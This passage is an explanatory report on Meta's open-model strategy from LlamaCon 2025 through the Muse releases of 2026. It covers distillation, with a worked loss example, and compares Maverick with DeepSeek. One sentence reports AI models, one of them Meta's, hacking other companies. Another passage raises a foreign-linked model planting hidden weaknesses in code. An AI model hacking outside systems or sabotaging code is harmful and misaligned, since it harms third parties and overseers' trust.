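Meta appears to have released neither Little Llama nor Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which Cox had included on a slide. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. The promised "dot" releases do not seem to have arrived either. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, on a site that now also lists Muse Spark 1.2, distinguishes Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but names no version after Llama 4.

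## What did Zuckerberg argue with Ali Ghodsi and Satya Nadella?

Zuckerberg argued that open models would overtake closed ones in quality because developers could combine the strengths of several open models. Nadella saw a use for both kinds. Meta turned to closed models in April 2026 and began releasing open weights again that August, but its strongest model was still closed in October.

### Combining the best of several models

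Zuckerberg told Patel that a year earlier Llama had been the only really innovative open model. Now it had strong competitors, which he presented to Ghodsi as an advantage. If DeepSeek or Qwen was better than Llama at something, developers could "take the best parts of the intelligence from different models" and produce exactly what they needed. BusinessGhana's *Meta's LlamaCon was all about undercutting OpenAI*, a reprint of TechCrunch's report, quotes him as saying that this was part of how open models would pass closed ones and that it felt like "sort of an unstoppable force". He counted any lab that released its models openly, including the Chinese ones, as an ally against the closed providers.

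The argument has a gap because OpenAI and Google can also download DeepSeek and Qwen, study them and train on their output, while nobody outside those companies can download their closed models. Combining open models would put them ahead of closed models only if some open models were already better at something, or if outside developers made improvements that the closed laboratories failed to copy.

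Zuckerberg had also predicted that open models would become the type developers used most in 2025. He recalled this prediction in his interview with Stratechery the day before the conference, and told Patel that it was "generally on track". More than a year later, Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, wrote that closed-model companies increasingly dominated the American market.

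As evidence, Ghodsi said that many of his customers' projects already used language models, and gave the example of Crisis Text Line, a counselling service that people reach by text message. According to AEI, the service uses a customised Llama to identify people at risk of self-harm or suicide. It has held millions of counselling conversations, so it has unusually good material for customising a model and strong reasons to keep that material private. The example supports open weights, but it involves adapting one model rather than combining several.

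Ghodsi also expected long context windows to make retrieval unnecessary, in which software searches a company's documents and gives the model only the relevant passages. Winkler doubted this because searching is many orders of magnitude cheaper than having a model read everything. Scout's poor results on long stories also cast doubt on Ghodsi's prediction.

Ghodsi wanted smaller models, a reasoning model and closer integration with agents from Meta. Zuckerberg could offer only Little Llama, which was unfinished. He told Patel that a Llama 4 reasoning model would come out "at some point", but that speed mattered more for the products Meta was building. He said consumer app users would rather have a generally good answer in half a second than wait half a minute for a better one.

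### How distillation works

Distillation is the main way to move ability from one model into another. A smaller model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of a large model, the teacher. Zuckerberg told Patel that a student could keep 90 or 95 percent of the teacher's intelligence at a tenth of the size. That was a rough estimate, and he did not tie it to a particular test. He said distillation was the whole value of a model like Behemoth, which was too big for most developers to run.

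In its standard form, distillation works like this:

1. The developer gives both models the same text, such as "The cat slept on the".
2. Each model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. A formula called the loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
4. Training changes the student's parameters slightly to make the loss smaller, and leaves the teacher alone.
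5. The process repeats over a very large number of passages.

A common choice of loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the teacher gives token i the probability p_i and the student gives it q_i, the loss is the sum over all tokens:

L = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only three possible tokens:

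| Next token | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| bed | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Before training, the loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), which comes to 0.392 − 0.139 − 0.069, or about 0.18. Training raises the student's score for "sofa", where its probability is 0.30 too low, and lowers its scores for "bed" and "roof", where its probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10 too high. With the probabilities in the last column, the loss falls to about 0.02.

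The student learns more this way than from ordinary text. If the original sentence ended in "sofa", ordinary training would treat "bed" and "roof" as equally wrong, but the teacher's probabilities show that "bed" is twice as likely as "roof".

Open weights help with distillation because a developer who runs the teacher model can see all its probabilities. A closed model's API usually returns only the text and at most a few of the probabilities. Developers can still train a student model on that text, a cruder form of distillation, though the provider's terms may forbid it.

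Mixing models is harder than Zuckerberg made it sound. Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen divide text into different tokens, so the rows of a table like the one above would not match. Developers usually train one model on another's written answers instead, which can work well. DeepSeek had used R1's answers to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, the kind of exchange between open models that Zuckerberg had in mind.

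### The risks of learning from Chinese models

Zuckerberg was more cautious about Chinese models in his interview with Patel than in the remarks to Ghodsi that TechCrunch reported. He said models encode values and ways of thinking. French testers of an early Llama had told Meta that its French was correct but sounded like an American's. Meta had also found certain values in some Chinese models, and he said light fine-tuning would not remove them.

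He also worried that a model with ties to a foreign government might write code with hidden weaknesses for that government's intelligence services to exploit later. A company that used such a model to secure its systems might discover the weaknesses only when somebody attacked them.

His answer was to distil selectively. He advised developers not to copy general language ability from a model unless they were willing to take on that model's values. He thought reasoning was safer to distil if they kept to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. They could then run security filters such as Meta's Llama Guard and Code Shield, and have experts look for unwanted behaviour in the finished model. He was "pretty confident" that these steps made distilling reasoning quite secure.

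That confidence is easier to accept for mathematics than for code, because a program can pass its tests and still contain a hidden weakness. If values do pass from one model to another, developers outside the United States have the same reason to be careful with Llama.

### Nadella's distillation factory

Nadella wanted to offer distillation as a service. According to GeekWire, he described a "distillation factory" on Microsoft's cloud that would shrink large general models into small ones for particular tasks. *5 Insights by Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sharma, 2025) credits the phrase to Zuckerberg but gives the same account of Nadella's plan, in which every organisation that subscribes to Microsoft 365 could have its own model. A company might use one model for customer service and another for searching internal documents.

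Nadella called distillation one of the most powerful uses of open models and said they had an advantage when companies wanted to fine-tune on their own data. But he did not share Zuckerberg's expectation that open models would win. Microsoft offered both open and closed models because its customers asked for both, and Briefly's *Open source has a 'massive role to play' in AI orchestration platforms* quotes Nadella as saying that "both of them are needed in the world". Offering both suited Microsoft, which could sell cloud computing whichever model customers chose and also had a large stake in OpenAI's success.

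Microsoft later limited its own use of distillation. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, Nadella said the company had built its new models from the ground up and used distillation only at the very end. He wanted models with a "clean lineage" that Microsoft could license to companies for further training. A distilled model's origins matter to a business that plans to sell it, a drawback Zuckerberg did not address when he argued for mixing models.

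### Did Maverick match DeepSeek at a smaller size?

Zuckerberg told Nadella that Maverick was as good as DeepSeek but much smaller. He was more careful with Patel, saying that the Llama 4 models were "in the same ballpark" as DeepSeek's on text and ahead on images, which DeepSeek's models could not handle. He also said that a comparison with R1 would have to wait for Meta's own reasoning model.

He was right that Maverick is smaller than DeepSeek V3, with 400 billion parameters compared with 671 billion. Maverick also uses 17 billion parameters for each token, compared with V3's 37 billion, so each token takes less computation.

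At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, Maverick needs about 400 GB of memory and V3 about 671 GB. A standard server with eight 80 GB H100 chips has 640 GB, so Maverick fits on one server, with room for the text it is processing, but V3 does not unless the developer compresses it further. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had chosen Llama 4's sizes with this in mind. But even at 4 bits per parameter, Maverick would need about 200 GB, far too much for an ordinary laptop. Winkler pointed out that the much smaller Qwen3 models were competitive with Llama 4, which made Maverick's advantage over DeepSeek less interesting to developers without a data centre.

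The evidence on Maverick's quality is mixed. Winkler found it in 38th place on LMArena, with DeepSeek in seventh, and suspected Zuckerberg of wishful thinking. But Winkler did not specify which DeepSeek model was seventh, and LMArena's user votes partly reflect style. On Artificial Analysis's standard tests, Maverick came within three points of DeepSeek's V3 and cost less to run. Still, Zuckerberg had no good evidence that people would like Maverick's answers as much as DeepSeek's.

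### How much of the code was AI writing?

The most widely reported exchange was about programming. When Zuckerberg asked how much of Microsoft's code came from AI, Nadella estimated 20 to 30 percent of the code in the company's repositories. He said AI was doing better in Python than in C++, and according to Winkler, he thought it was particularly good at writing tests. SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft’s code* (2025) noted that Google had just given a similar figure, but that neither company had explained how it measured the share. Counting every line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool would give a much higher percentage than counting only work that AI did alone.

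Nadella asked the same question in return, and Zuckerberg had no figure for Meta. AEI's attendee attributed about 30 percent to both companies, but SiliconANGLE, GeekWire and *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (Winkler and Crouse, 2025) all report that Zuckerberg did not give a number. He predicted that, for Llama, "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" within the next year, with the share rising after that. He told Patel that AI would write most of the code for this work within 12 to 18 months, and that he meant agents that could run tests and find problems, not autocomplete.

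Both deadlines have passed, but Meta's public statements do not show whether he was right. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's engineers were creating apps "in a fraction of the time" it used to take, but he did not say what share of the code AI wrote. Meta had also replaced Llama with a new family of models before the first deadline, so the project in his forecast no longer existed in the same form.

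Nadella and Zuckerberg were more cautious about the wider economy. Nadella compared AI with electricity, which factories took about 50 years to use well because they had to change how people worked. Zuckerberg replied that "we're all investing now as if it's not going to take 50 years".

### Meta closes its best models, then opens some

Patel had asked whether Meta would still need to release open models if other companies were doing so. Zuckerberg said he worried that those companies were open only because Meta was, and might stop if Meta stopped. He cited Android, which had started open and become increasingly closed.

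Three months later, Zuckerberg was preparing to make Meta itself more closed. In a July 2025 post about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). By then he had set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026), Meta had paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI.

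The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that handles images and can coordinate several agents. Developers finally had a strong reasoning model from Meta, but it was closed, so they could not download it. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In July, Meta began selling access to its models through the Meta Model API. This undercut his 2024 argument that open release was safe for Meta because it did not sell access.

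Meta returned to open weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse model. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 15 GB, so it can run on a well-equipped laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, as 76.0 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.6 and 66.6 percent for Google's Gemma 4.

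Glimmer's licence differed more from Llama's. Glimmer came out under Apache 2.0, the same licence as Qwen3, without Llama's limits on large companies and Europeans. Zuckerberg had told Patel that Llama's terms were not onerous, but that Meta would reconsider them if they led developers to choose other models.

### The new argument for openness

On the day of Glimmer's release, Meta published Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. In 2024 he had mainly argued that openness would improve Llama and protect Meta from dependence on a competitor, but now his main argument was about power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argued that widely available AI for cybersecurity would help defenders find and repair weaknesses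 before attackers used them.

The argument is weaker where attack is easier than defence. Zuckerberg acknowledged that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster development of cures. He wrote that Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful cases began to appear. But a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, as Meta learned when the first Llama leaked.

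He also defended distillation, which had become a political issue. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from using it to extract abilities from American models, and that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing so. Zuckerberg wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and said the United States should make its own more competitive by loosening rules on distillation and training data. Looser rules would also help Meta learn from competitors whose models were better than its own.

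Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed that open models were important but said only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, objected to the whole plan. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

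On October 15, Meta kept its promise to open a larger model by releasing Muse Spark Open. It is the model Meta had been offering as Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token, so it is larger than DeepSeek V3 on both counts and would not fit on the eight-chip server that Zuckerberg had designed Maverick for. Meta says it can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", so it is less open than Glimmer.

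Muse Spark Open was the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to Meta, but Meta had released the more capable Muse Wonder three days earlier, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). AiSeek counts Muse Spark Open as only the second open-weight Muse model, after Glimmer, so Wonder was closed. Keeping the newest model closed and opening an older one fits a change in Zuckerberg's view of competition. In 2024 he had written that Meta would not lose a massive advantage by giving away any one model. In the August essay he wrote that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable".
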